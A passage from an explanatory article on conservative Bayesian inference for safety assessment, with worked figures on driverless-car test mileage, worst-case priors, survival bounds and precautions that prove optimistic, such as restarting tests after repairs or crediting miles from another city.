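The two methods require the same mileage when the prior confidence in the goal is about 49%. Higher prior confidence shortens the test, and at 95% no test is needed, because a car that meets the goal also meets the bound. The assessor therefore needs good grounds for the prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simulations, or from checks on a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop. They would start with the share of similar systems verified in a similar way that later proved free of safety faults,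 then lower that figure to be cautious.

A single fatality greatly changes the result. The table gives the total mileage needed for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. The top row uses the standard classical test, and the other rows use the formula of Zhao and colleagues.

| Method | No fatality | One fatality |
|---|---|---|
| Classical test | 275 million miles | 435 million miles |
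| CBI, 90% prior confidence in the goal | 69 million miles | 1.56 billion miles |
| CBI, 10% prior confidence in the goal | 476 million miles | 1.96 billion miles |

With 90% prior confidence, one death multiplies the required mileage by more than 20 because it changes where the worst case places the favourable belief. Before the death, the worst case placed it at the design goal, the least safe rate it could have. After the death, the worst case places it at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵, because a car that safe would almost never have killed anyone, so the death counts heavily against it. The floor had no effect when the record was clean, but now the requirement would fall to about 920 million miles if the assessor could justify a floor of 10⁻¹². With no floor, one death would permanently reduce the worst-case confidence to zero.

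The gap between the methods grows with the number of deaths in the record. To support a bound 20% better than the human rate from a record with 43 deaths, RAND's method needs about 5 billion miles and CBI about 79 billion. Zhao and colleagues defend the difference as in the interest of public safety, because CBI adds no hidden optimistic assumptions. But much of the difference arises because CBI allows the favourable belief to lie at a death rate of 10⁻¹⁵. An assessor who has reason to think the car is good, but that its death rate is higher than that, should say so in the partial prior.

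These calculations are several years old. The figures of 69 and 476 million miles in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) had been presented at a conference in 2019. When the RAND study came out, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that Google's successor company Waymo had reached 271 million miles with no driver by September 2026. That is nearly four times the lowest figure in the table and just short of RAND's 275 million.

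Waymo's safety results are mostly about injuries. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's comparison with human drivers, and Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports a larger reduction for serious crashes. Neither percentage can be used in a calculation about deaths, which requires a count of deaths. At the 2013 human rate, we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles. That rate includes everyone who died on American roads, regardless of fault, so a fair count for driverless cars would include deaths that other drivers caused.

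If the count were zero, an assessor who began with 90% confidence in the design goal would now have at least 99.4% confidence that the cars are as safe as human drivers. One who began with 10% would have at least 67%. If the count were one, the guaranteed confidence would be below 0.01% even for the assessor who began with 90%. This would not mean that the cars were probably worse than human drivers, because some priors that fit the partial prior would still give high confidence. But the assessor would have no grounds for choosing those priors over the others. All these figures assume that the death rate stayed the same for the whole 271 million miles, although companies update their cars and move them to new places.

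### More intervals and recorded failures

Researchers had to prove each of the earlier theorems separately, often with a method that suited only one problem. Salako and Muhammad replaced many of these proofs with a general solution for the probability that a system survives its next m demands. Their theorem holds for any number of intervals in the partial prior and any number of failures in the record.

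The position of each point depends on an attractor, a pfd value that the equations determine. When the record has no failures, each point sits as close to the attractor as its interval allows. The 2011 theorem has the same pattern. Its attractor is z, and the favourable nine-tenths of the belief sit at 10⁻⁴ because that is as close to z as they can get. When the record has failures, there is also a repeller, a lower value that pushes points away. Points below the repeller go to the bottom of their intervals, just as the good point for the driverless car dropped to the floor after a death.

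In the 90% example, if the system fails once and handles a million other demands correctly, the worst-case probability that it survives its next demand is zero. The partial prior allows the favourable 90% of the probability to lie at a pfd of exactly 0, which the failure rules out. Only the doubtful 10% is left, and it may lie at a pfd arbitrarily close to 1. Salako and Muhammad expect readers to find this too conservative, but call that reaction "misguided" because the assessor has stated nothing that excludes such a prior. The assessor can avoid this result by justifying at least three intervals, including one for software that is very reliable but not perfect.

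The general theorem can also be used to test how much an ordinary prior contributes to a conclusion. With a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands give a 99% chance that the next 46 will also be failure-free. Salako and Muhammad kept only that prior's probabilities for a pfd up to 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. With these three facts alone, the same claim requires 46,861 failure-free demands. If the record includes one failure, the total required is 9,229 demands with the uniform prior and 52,320 with CBI. Most of the evidence's apparent strength under the uniform prior came from the prior's exact shape, which few assessors could defend.

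As the assessor justifies probabilities for more and narrower intervals, the worst case approaches the answer that the complete prior would give. Ordinary Bayesian inference is therefore the limiting case of CBI in which the assessor has a justified probability for every interval, however small.

### What the theorem guarantees

In the 90% example, the worst-case mean pfd after 1,000 failure-free demands is 0.00014. The theorem guarantees that every complete prior with 90% of its probability on pfd values up to 10⁻⁴ gives a posterior mean no higher than this. No smaller bound would hold for all these priors, because at least one of them reaches 0.00014. For some other quantities, priors can come arbitrarily close to the limit but never reach it, because the worst point lies on a boundary that its interval excludes.

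The guarantee holds only if the partial prior is justified, the record is accurate, and the statistical model is right, which here means independent demands with a constant pfd. If the assessor had grounds for only 80% confidence, the theorem would still be valid, but its result would rest on a prior the assessor could not justify. The theorem also does not guarantee that the true pfd is below 0.00014.

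After 1,000 demands, the worst-case prior allows only two values for the pfd, 0.0001 and 0.00114. Nobody could believe that about a real system, and the assessor still believes only the 90% statement.

In CBI, the set of priors that fit the partial prior never changes, and Bayes' theorem updates each of them in the usual way. The tests only affect which of them gives the most pessimistic answer. So although the worst-case prior changes with every test, the assessor isn't revising a prior after seeing the data. That would be a serious error, because a prior in Bayesian inference is supposed to come before the data.

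For the same reason, an assessor who receives new test results must go back to the original 90% statement and search again for the worst-case prior using the complete record, rather than reuse the previous one.

Statisticians had studied sets of priors long before CBI, in a field called robust Bayesian analysis. They usually calculate the highest and lowest posterior values and use the difference to judge how much the choice of prior matters. In the 90% example after 1,000 successes, the mean pfd could be anything from 0 to 0.00014. A prior that puts nine-tenths of the belief at 0 and the rest at 1 gives a mean of 0, because the first success rules out a pfd of 1. An assessor who uses CBI reports only the pessimistic value and asks whether the system would be acceptable even at that value.

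## Can one assumption be cautious for one claim and optimistic for another?

Yes, because the worst-case prior for one quantity is usually not the worst for another. Bishop and colleagues warned of this in 2011. Zhao and colleagues repeated the warning in 2020, because they thought assessors who had found an assumption cautious for one purpose were likely to trust it for every purpose.

### Three quantities, three worst cases

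Suppose the system in the 90% example has passed 1,000 demands. An assessor might want to know its mean pfd, how confident to be in a bound of 2 × 10⁻³, or how likely it is to survive the next 1,000 demands. For all three quantities, the worst case puts the favourable 90% of the belief at a pfd of 10⁻⁴, but it puts the doubtful 10% at a different pfd for each.

| Quantity for which the prior is the worst case | Doubtful tenth at | Mean pfd | Confidence in 2 × 10⁻³ | Chance of surviving 1,000 more demands |
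|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pfd | 0.00114 | 1.39 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% | 88.3% |
| Confidence in 2 × 10⁻³ | just above 0.002 | 1.31 × 10⁻⁴ | 98.4% | 89.2% |
| Survival | 0.00082 | 1.37 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% | 88.1% |

The most pessimistic figure in each column is on the diagonal, so none of these priors is the worst for more than one quantity.

Confidence in a bound depends only on whether the pfd is above or below it, so the worst case puts the doubt just above the bound, as it did for the driverless car. The mean also depends on how high the doubtful value is. For survival, a system with a pfd of 0.005 already has less than a 1% chance of surviving 1,000 demands, so a higher pfd would hardly lower that chance, but it would make the clean record less likely. The worst doubtful value is therefore lower for survival than for the mean.

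Suppose the assessor uses the worst-case prior for the mean to calculate confidence in the bound of 2 × 10⁻³. Both of the prior's points, 0.0001 and 0.00114, are below the bound, so the calculated confidence is 100%. The assessor's stated belief supports only 98.4%. Using this prior removes the remaining 1.6 percentage points of doubt, so the assessor would conclude that 1,000 tests had proved the bound.

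The opposite mistake has a smaller effect here. The worst-case prior for the bound gives a mean pfd of 1.31 × 10⁻⁴, about 6% below the true worst case.

### Why the mistake is always optimistic

The search for the worst case of one quantity covers every prior consistent with the partial prior, including the worst-case priors for other quantities. Those other priors may give an equally pessimistic value, but not a more pessimistic one. So if an assessor uses the worst-case prior for a different quantity, any resulting error is optimistic relative to the evidence.

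Occasionally the swap does no harm, because the two priors coincide. In the 90% example, this happens after about 545 successes, when both priors put their doubtful tenth very close to 0.002 and give 96.2% confidence in the bound. With the 546th success, the doubtful value in the worst-case prior for the mean drops just below 0.002, so an assessor using that prior for the bound would see the confidence jump from 96.2% to 100%.

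Zhao and colleagues plotted the mistake in both directions for driverless cars, and both times the results were too optimistic. The error can be enormous early in a test. The assessor who was 90% confident in the car's design goal needed 69 million fatality-free miles for 95% confidence in the human-driver bound. After only two miles, the worst-case prior for the mean puts the remaining 10% of its probability at a death rate of about 0.34 per mile. A car that dangerous would have only a 43% chance of driving two miles without a death, so two fatality-free miles reduce the probability of that rate from 10% to 4.6%. An assessor who used this prior for the bound would therefore claim more than 95% confidence after two miles, when the true worst-case confidence would still be 90%.

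### Treating the mean as the true value

Many engineers avoid priors by estimating the mean pfd and then calculating as if it were the system's true pfd. Strigini and Wright proved that this shortcut gives a conservative estimate of the chance that the system survives a given number of demands.

Let m be the mean pfd and t the number of demands. A system with pfd x survives t demands with probability (1 − x)ᵗ. Plotted against x, this is a curve that bends upwards, so it never falls below the straight line that touches it at x = m:

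(1 − x)ᵗ ≥ (1 − m)ᵗ − t(1 − m)ᵗ⁻¹(x − m)

We then average both sides over the assessor's beliefs about x. The term x − m averages to zero, because m is the mean. This leaves

chance of surviving t demands ≥ (1 − m)ᵗ

which is Jensen's inequality applied to survival. It holds for every distribution with mean m, so an assessor who knows only the mean can use it safely. A similar result holds for systems that run continuously with an unknown but constant failure rate.

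The theorem also helps an assessor who has found the worst-case mean by conservative Bayesian inference. In the 90% example, that mean is 1.39 × 10⁻⁴ after 1,000 successes. If the assessor treats it as the true pfd, the calculated chance of surviving another 1,000 demands is 87.0%. Bishop and colleagues called this calculation incorrect, and it does miss the exact worst case of 88.1%, but the theorem shows that the error is pessimistic. Every prior that fits the 90% statement has a mean of at most 1.39 × 10⁻⁴ after the tests, so every such prior gives a survival chance of at least 87.0%.

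An assessor can therefore reuse the worst-case mean, but not the prior that produced it, because that prior gives a slightly optimistic survival chance of 88.3%. The assessor can also use the mean, but not the prior, to calculate confidence in the bound. By Markov's inequality, a mean of 1.39 × 10⁻⁴ leaves at most a 7% chance that the pfd is above 2 × 10⁻³. The resulting 93% confidence is safe, though much weaker than the 98.4% that a separate search would give.

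### Wider uncertainty can mean better survival

The theorem's lower limit applies when the assessor is certain that the pfd equals its mean, m. Any uncertainty around the same mean raises the chance of surviving more than one demand. Strigini and Wright also found the upper limit, 1 − m, which applies when the assessor gives probability m to the system failing on every demand and probability 1 − m to it never failing.

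With a mean pfd of 10⁻⁴, these limits on the chance of failure within 1,000 demands are 0.01% and 9.5%. An assessor who treats the mean as the true value could overstate the risk almost a thousandfold and reject a system that is quite safe.

Strigini and Wright compare two systems to show that the mean can mislead. One has a mean pfd of 10⁻⁴ with almost no uncertainty around it, and survives 1,000 demands with probability 0.905. The other has a mean pfd of 10⁻², a hundred times worse, but its distribution is close to the extreme case that gives the upper limit, so it survives 1,000 demands with probability close to 0.99.

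To see why, imagine a hundred systems of each kind. In the group with the worse mean, one system fails every time and 99 never fail. In the other group, every system has a small chance of failing on each demand, and after 1,000 demands each, nine or ten will have failed at least once. If a single failure is a catastrophe, operators withdraw the system afterwards, so it makes no difference that the system that always fails would have failed 999 more times.

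A pfd of exactly zero is implausible for hardware. For software, it means that the program has no relevant design faults, which Strigini and Wright consider possible for very simple programs. Their comparison does not require a pfd of exactly zero, because one close enough to zero gives nearly the same chance of survival.

They also proved more generally that moving two separate portions of a distribution's probability apart always raises the chance of surviving more than one demand, provided the lighter portion moves proportionately further so that the mean stays the same. Variance, the usual measure of spread, does not reliably indicate the chance of survival, since two distributions with the same mean and variance can have different chances.

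### Ranking two systems

A buyer choosing between two systems for a single demand is right to take the one with the lower mean pfd, because the chance of surviving one demand is exactly 1 − m, where m is the mean pfd. Over two demands, the system with the higher mean can be more likely to survive, unless its mean is at least about twice the other. Strigini and Wright found that a lower mean guarantees better survival only while the number of demands is below roughly the ratio of the two means. For means of 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴, that is about a hundred demands.

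A reversal can occur without extreme distributions. Another of their examples compares a system whose mean pfd is 0.1, with wide uncertainty, and one whose mean is 0.05, with narrow uncertainty. Both use smooth beta distributions, which are common in statistics for representing unknown probabilities. The system with the worse mean is more likely to survive any run of more than 32 demands. Its chance of surviving 100 demands is about 7%, compared with about 1% for the other system.

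The better choice also depends on what the buyer wants the system for. Strigini and Wright imagine two types of hardware component with the same average failure record, one consistent and the other erratic, with some items failing early and others lasting extremely well. A buyer who will replace each failed item and cares only about the total number of failures has no reason to prefer either type. A buyer who plans preventive maintenance may prefer the consistent type. If a single failure would be catastrophic, the erratic type is the safer purchase.

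Many people find this hard to accept. Strigini and Wright ran experiments in which lay people chose between games of chance or between medicines with different risks of side effects. The participants sensibly preferred a lower average chance of failure, but they often chose the more predictable option even when it gave them a lower probability of winning. Professionals also have a reason to prefer predictable systems. If an accident reveals that a system had a very high pfd, the public may condemn whoever approved it, even if approving it was the choice least likely to lead to an accident.

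### Overconfident experts

Safety analysts worry that experts are overconfident and give ranges that are too narrow, so they may widen them. Strigini and Wright quote a US nuclear industry handbook as saying that analysts often assign more variance than the data support "to be conservative". If the mean stays the same, the extra variance raises the predicted chance of survival, so the precaution is optimistic.

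They give the example of a developer and a regulator who have agreed on a mean pfd but not on the uncertainty around it. Suppose the mean is 10⁻⁴ and the system must survive 1,000 demands. If both sides treat the mean as exact, the predicted chance of failure is 9.5%. But the regulator insists on a wide range, to be careful. The two sides settle on a 90% probability that the pfd is 10⁻⁵ and a 10% probability that it is 9.1 × 10⁻⁴, which leaves the mean at 10⁻⁴. The predicted chance of failure falls to 6.9%, so the regulator's caution has made the system look safer.

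Strigini and Wright conclude that it can be prudent to accept an overconfident expert's narrow range, and that underconfidence may be the greater danger. This advice applies only when the expert's mean is trustworthy, which is a hard condition to satisfy. As the 90% example showed, a small doubt about high pfd values can contribute most of the mean. An expert who underestimates that doubt will usually give a mean that is too low as well as a range that is too narrow. Adding the missing doubt then raises both the mean and the predicted chance of failure on the next demand. An assessor correcting for overconfidence therefore needs to check whether the expert's mean is wrong or only the range.

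### Where the survival theorem stops

The theorem concerns the probability of getting through a period with no failures. If the system returns to service after each failure, the expected number of failures in t demands is t × m, however uncertain the pfd is. Over 1,000 demands, the system with a mean pfd of 10⁻⁴ would fail 0.1 times on average. The one with a mean of 10⁻² would fail ten times, a hundred times as many, even though it is almost ten times less likely to fail at all. Strigini and Wright also show that treating the mean as the true pfd gives no general upper or lower limit on the probability of a particular number of failures. If two systems have the same mean and one is more likely to have no failures, it must also be more likely to have many.

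A regulator who asks for confidence in a bound may also reach a different verdict. There is about a 1% chance that the system with the worse mean fails on every demand, so nobody can be more than about 99% confident that its pfd is below 10⁻³. If the rule requires 99.9% confidence, that system is rejected and the more predictable one is accepted, even though the more predictable one is more likely to have an accident.

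Testing can undo the advantage of wide uncertainty too. Suppose two priors each put 90% of the belief on a pfd of 10⁻⁴. The narrower prior puts the remaining 10% on 0.5, while the wider one splits it equally between 0.1 and 0.9. Their means are the same, and before testing, the wider prior gives a very slightly better chance of surviving the next hundred demands. After ten successes, that chance is 99.0% with the narrower prior but only 97.1% with the wider one, because ten successes almost rule out a pfd of 0.5 but not one of 0.1.

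An assessor who has test results should therefore update the whole prior before calculating the mean. The theorem also applies to the updated mean. An assessor who keeps only the original mean and treats it as certain will still make a conservative prediction, but successful tests cannot improve it. For systems with several uncertain components, using the mean for each is not always conservative.

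### When several quantities matter

In 2025, Salako and Muhammad described conservatism as relative to what the assessor has observed, which beliefs the assessor can justify, the statistical model, and the claim. If any of these changes, the assessor has to search for the worst case again.

Leaving out some of the evidence counts as a change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor in a driverless car that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard. Suppose the log records each failure but not its type. An assessor who applies conservative Bayesian inference to the total number of failures might expect a conservative answer. If there are no failures, the answer is the same as if the log had distinguished the two types.

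In one example, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. Restoring 95% confidence then takes about 10 trillion further successes if the analysis accounts for the type of failure, roughly a thousand times as many as if it ignores the type. If the assessor cannot find out which type occurred, the safe course is to calculate the worst case for each and report the lowest confidence.

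When an assumption is cautious for one claim about a system and optimistic for another, the assessor can sometimes avoid the problem by finding the one quantity the decision depends on. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) does this for the introduction of a new type of system. The operator has to keep the risk of mishaps acceptable at each stage, and uses the record of safe operation to justify the next expansion. That decision depends on the chance of getting through the coming period safely, so the operator needs a worst case for that chance.

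A regulator may instead set separate limits on the mean pfd, the confidence in a bound and the chance of survival. The assessor should run a separate search for the worst case of each. In the 90% example after 1,000 successes, these searches give a mean of at most 1.39 × 10⁻⁴, at least 98.4% confidence in 2 × 10⁻³, and at least an 88.1% chance of surviving another 1,000 demands. Every prior that fits the assessor's statement satisfies all three bounds, although no single prior gives all three worst values. If the system meets each limit in that limit's worst case, it meets them all whichever of these priors is right.

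Searching for the worst case of each claim separately is too pessimistic when the decision depends on their total. Suppose an operator will lose a certain sum if the system fails in the next 1,000 demands, and the same sum again if its pfd turns out to be above 2 × 10⁻³ and it needs a redesign. Adding the two worst cases gives an expected loss of 13.5% of that sum. But the two cases can't both hold, because the worst case for survival puts the doubtful tenth of the probability below 2 × 10⁻³ and the worst case for the redesign puts it above. A single search for the largest expected total loss gives 12.4%.

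A single search of this kind requires someone to decide how much each outcome matters relative to the others. This is hard when the outcomes have no common scale, as when a buyer wants a system to be reliable, secure and easy to maintain. Salako and Muhammad leave conservative assessment with several such objectives to future work.

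## Which common precautions turn out to be optimistic?

Several precautions that engineers and regulators take in good faith are cautious in some circumstances but can make a system look safer than the evidence supports in others. An assessor may judge a new system by its predecessor's record, restart a test after a repair, begin from a prior that favours no value, count the miles a car drove in another city, or add a second argument to a safety case.

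### Judging a new system by its predecessor

Engineers often replace a safety system with a newer one that does the same job. French railway law requires such a change to leave safety at least as high as before, and the US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval route for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Littlewood and colleagues noticed that several industries reason this way, but found no one who had worked out what the reasoning implies in terms of probability.

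Suppose the assessor has a complete prior for the old system's pfd and is certain that the new system is no worse. Using the old system's prior for the new one gives the new system no credit for being better. This is cautious before testing, since no prior that fits these beliefs gives the new system a higher mean pfd, but it becomes optimistic after successful tests.

For example, suppose the assessor gives the old system a 90% chance of having a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴ and a 10% chance of 10⁻². If the assessor uses the same prior for the new system and it passes 1,000 demands, the mean pfd falls to 0.00010, because a system with a pfd of 10⁻² would almost never pass that many. However, "no worse than 10⁻²" also allows a pfd of 0.00114, the value that gives the highest mean after 1,000 successes. The mean is then 0.00014, because a system with that lower pfd is more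 likely to pass the tests, so passing them removes less of the doubt.

Littlewood and colleagues proved a theorem for any continuous prior on the old system's pfd. In the worst case, the new system has the same pfd as the old one if the old one's pfd is below a certain value z, and a pfd of exactly z if the old one's is higher. The value of z is 1 before testing and falls as the new system passes more demands. The table uses one of their examples, in which the prior for the old system is a Beta(0.9, 900) distribution, with a mean just under 10⁻³.

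| Failure-free demands | z | Worst-case mean pfd | Mean pfd from the copied prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9.99 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.99 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 1.50 × 10⁻³ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.73 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 2.38 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.26 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100,000 | 3.63 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.63 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.92 × 10⁻⁶ |

After 100,000 passed tests, the copied prior gives a mean probability of failure on demand (pfd) that is a third of the worst-case mean. Before testing, about 95% of the belief lay above a pfd of 3.63 × 10⁻⁵. With the copied prior, only 2% remains above that value after the tests. In the worst case, 64% of the belief is still at 3.63 × 10⁻⁵, because a system with that pfd has a fair chance of passing all the tests.

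Few assessors can be certain of an improvement. If the assessor in this example is only 90% confident that the new system is no worse, the worst-case mean after 100,000 passes is 1.14 × 10⁻⁴, about 13 times the figure from the copied prior.

Often the assessor has only a bound for the old system, such as 99% confidence that its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 10⁻³. Adding 90% confidence that the new system is no worse guarantees only 89% confidence that the new system meets the same bound, since the 1% doubt and the 10% doubt may not overlap. The rest of the calculation is the same as for a single system. The worst-case mean pfd is 0.111 before testing, 0.0051 after ten passed tests and 0.00104 after a thousand.

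The remedy is to state how confident one is that the new system improves on the old, and to search for the worst case over both systems together. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had quantified that confidence. For bug fixes they suggest 50% as a cautious figure, because programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. They also warn that a more reliable component can make the whole system less reliable if its specification wrongly describes what the system needs from it.

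### Starting the count again after a repair

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a plan to test a nuclear reactor's protection system. The system had to handle 5,000 simulated demands without failing, slightly more than the classical test requires for 99% confidence in a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³. If it failed, the engineers would have to find and remove the fault. Some people proposed then treating the repaired software as new and repeating the same test. They considered this conservative because it gave no credit for the demands the system had handled before it failed.

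Restarting the count also discards the failure, which is evidence against the system. A failure early in the test suggests that the software is of poor quality, or that the problem is harder than the developers thought. If the engineers kept repeating the test without fixing anything, the system would eventually pass. With a pfd of exactly 10⁻³, it would pass about once in a hundred attempts.

Littlewood and Wright instead keep the whole record and assume that the repair left the pfd unchanged. With a uniform prior, the mean pfd after n demands with r failures is

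(r + 1)/(n + 2)

The first failure doubles the top of this fraction, so the total number of demands must roughly double to bring the mean back down. To support a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands, the system needs 4,602 demands if it never fails, 9,229 in total if it fails once, and 13,855 if it fails twice.

A requirement for 99% confidence in a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³ also takes 4,602 failure-free demands, but one failure raises the total only to 6,635. The table shows how many more successes are needed under each requirement after a first failure. Restarting the count would always require 4,602 more.

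| First failure on demand | Further successes for 99% confidence in 10⁻³ | Further successes for a 99% chance of surviving 46 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

If the requirement is confidence in the bound, restarting is too lenient when the failure comes before demand 2,033 and too strict when it comes later. If the requirement is survival, restarting is always too lenient, even when the system fails on the last demand of the test. Littlewood and Wright prefer the survival requirement for safety-critical systems, partly because it makes every failed test count against the system. They also point out that it concerns how well the system will perform, which is what people want to know.

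Assuming that a software repair changed nothing is pessimistic if the repair worked. Littlewood and Wright defend the assumption because some faults contribute very little to the probability of failure on demand, so even a perfect repair may barely reduce it. But the assumption is optimistic if the repair introduced a worse fault, and they admit that their method does not cover this possibility. That risk was the original reason for treating repaired software as new.

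An assessor with this worry could treat the repaired software as a new system that replaces the old one. The failure would then count as evidence about the old version, and the assessor's stated confidence that the repair did no harm would limit how far the old version's successes count as evidence about the new one.

### Using a flat prior to express ignorance

Littlewood and Wright used a uniform prior for an example in which the assessor knows nothing in advance. This prior looks very pessimistic because it gives an untested system an even chance of failing on its first demand and puts 99.99% of the belief on pfd values above 10⁻⁴.

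Most of that pessimism disappears quickly, because the prior puts 99% of the belief above 10⁻², and a thousand successes all but rule out such values. It puts only about 0.014% between 10⁻⁴ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, where a system could pass thousands of tests and still fall short of the requirement.

When Salako and Muhammad kept only three of the uniform prior's probabilities, the requirement for surviving the next 46 demands rose from 4,602 failure-free demands to 46,861. The uniform prior and the worst-case prior both give a 99.99% probability that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) exceeds 10⁻⁴. The requirement rose because the uniform prior places nearly all of that 99.99% at much higher pfds, which failure-free tests can easily rule out, while the worst-case prior at 46,861 demands places all of it at about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴.

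The gap between the uniform prior and the worst case remains for other requirements. With the uniform prior, 4,602 successes are also enough for a 90% chance of surviving the next 500 demands, or an 82% chance of surviving the next 1,000. In the worst case, these require 49,322 and 51,882 successes, respectively. After nine failures, a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands requires a total of 46,239 demands with the uniform prior and 245,460 in the worst case.

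Assessors cannot correct for this by multiplying every uniform-prior result by ten, because the gap depends on which probabilities they keep. Moving Salako and Muhammad's dividing line from 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ lowers the requirement with no failures to about 39,000 demands, but raises the total with one failure from 52,320 to 59,357.

Statisticians disagree about which prior expresses ignorance. The main alternative to the uniform prior is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which puts more belief near 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues included it in their study of driverless cars because regulatory guidance suggests it. For 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, the uniform prior requires 275 million miles without a death, while the Jeffreys prior requires only about 176 million. An assessor who knows nothing has no reason to choose the prior that requires fewer miles.

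Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles a self-driving car with one death on its record would need to have driven to support a bound of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile. The uniform prior required 1.15 billion miles and the Jeffreys prior required 948 million. Conservative Bayesian inference required 3.88 billion, even for an assessor who started with 90% confidence that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers.

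Flat priors can also be too pessimistic. An assessor with good evidence about how a system was built may need far fewer tests than a uniform prior would require. Conservative Bayesian inference is a better approach. If the evidence supports no prior beliefs, testing cannot guarantee any confidence in a bound, because all the prior probability could lie just above it. Using a flat prior hides this problem by adding beliefs the assessor does not have.

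### Crediting a car with miles driven elsewhere

When a company moves its driverless cars to a new city or updates their software, it already has a record from the old city or version. Counting all the old miles would be too generous, so the company might count them only because it has good reason to think the new city or version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues worked out how strong a safety claim this reasoning supports.

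In the paper's example, the assessor is again 90% confident that the car meets its design goal, but only in City A, where it has driven without a death. The assessor is also 80% confident that the death rate in City B is no higher than in City A, and wants to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers in City B. (One sentence in the paper describes the claim as a hundred times safer, but the calculation is for parity.) The worst-case prior then contains three possibilities.

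| Possibility | Belief | Death rate in City A | Death rate in City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car meets its goal in both cities | 70% | 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The car is slightly worse than human drivers in both | 10% | 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The car is almost perfect in A but slightly worse than human drivers in B | 20% | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ |

Miles without a death in City A make the second possibility less likely, but not the third. The next table shows how many miles without a death the car must still drive in City B, using the formula from Zhao and colleagues.

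| Miles without a death in City A | Miles needed in B, with 99% confidence that B is no worse | Miles needed in B, with 80% confidence that B is no worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 million | 194 million |
| 69 million | 19 million | 177 million |
| 358 million | 0 | 161 million |
| 10 billion | 0 | 258 million |
| 20 billion | 59 million | 359 million |

If the assessor were certain that City B was no worse than City A, every mile driven in City A would count as a mile in City B, and 69 million would be enough. If the assessor is only 99% confident of this, the car has to drive 19 million more miles in City B. At 80% confidence, it has to drive about 177 million more (Zhao and colleagues give around 170 million), so the 69 million miles in City A save only 17 million in City B.

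Beyond a certain point, a longer clean record in City A makes the requirement in City B harder to meet. A car that just meets its design goal would cause about one death in 10 billion miles, so it would have only a 34% chance of driving that far without one. An almost perfect car would almost certainly succeed. The clean record therefore makes it more likely that the car is almost perfect in City A, which in the worst case is exactly when it is not safe enough in City B. With 80% confidence, once the car has driven more than about 3.7 billion miles in City A, it needs more miles in City B than if it had never driven in City A.

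In this example, the assessor has 90% confidence that the car meets its design goal in City A, but knows about City B only through the comparison. Zhao and colleagues consider the objection that the assessor might do better to ignore City A, because a car that had never been there could prove itself in City B in 69 million miles. But that figure is based on 90% confidence that the car meets its design goal in City B, which the assessor doesn't have.

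In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) studied an assessor who does have 90% confidence in the goal for each city. They rounded the human death rate to 10⁻⁸, so a single city requires 75.5 million miles. According to their formulas, if the assessor is also 95% confident that City B is no worse than City A, 75.5 million clean miles in City A reduce the requirement in City B to about 51 million.

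If the assessor is only 80% confident, the record from City A never helps. A single clean mile there raises the requirement in City B from 75.5 million miles to 87 million, because the stated beliefs allow for a car that is safe in City B but kills someone on every mile in City A. The first clean mile in City A rules this out, which removes some of the favourable belief about City B and lowers the guaranteed confidence there from 90% to 88.9%. Nobody would believe in such a car, but the assessor can exclude it only by justifying a further statement about how the two cities are related.

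The exact statement matters, and different evidence supports different statements. Salako and colleagues give several examples:

- Engineers add an independent safety monitor to an old system. The new system can then fail only on demands where the old one would also have failed, so it is no worse whatever the old system's pfd was. The remaining doubt is about whether the monitor has introduced a new problem.
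- Developers build a replacement using a better method. Systems built that way are usually better, but this one may be unusually poor, or the old one may have been unusually good.
- Testers use a simulator that presents difficult demands more often than real operation does. If they know which types of demand this system fails on most often, its pfd in the simulator must be higher than in real use. If they know only which types usually cause trouble for similar systems, they can claim a higher pfd only on average.

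People might describe any of these as 95% confidence in an improvement, but the formal versions can support quite different claims. Salako and colleagues warn assessors not to pick whichever version gives the best result. With every version they studied, a very long clean record in the first setting eventually increases the testing needed in the second.

A comparison between settings can also be wrong. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of engineers who reused the Ariane IV rocket's guidance platform in Ariane V, wrongly believing that the new rocket would place no greater demands on it. Under the standard IEC 61508, a record of past use counts only for an identical system in identical conditions, which guards against such errors. Salako and colleagues find this too strict, because a record from a slightly different setting is still relevant, though less so. They prefer to quantify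 the doubt about the comparison and include it in the calculation.

### Adding a second argument

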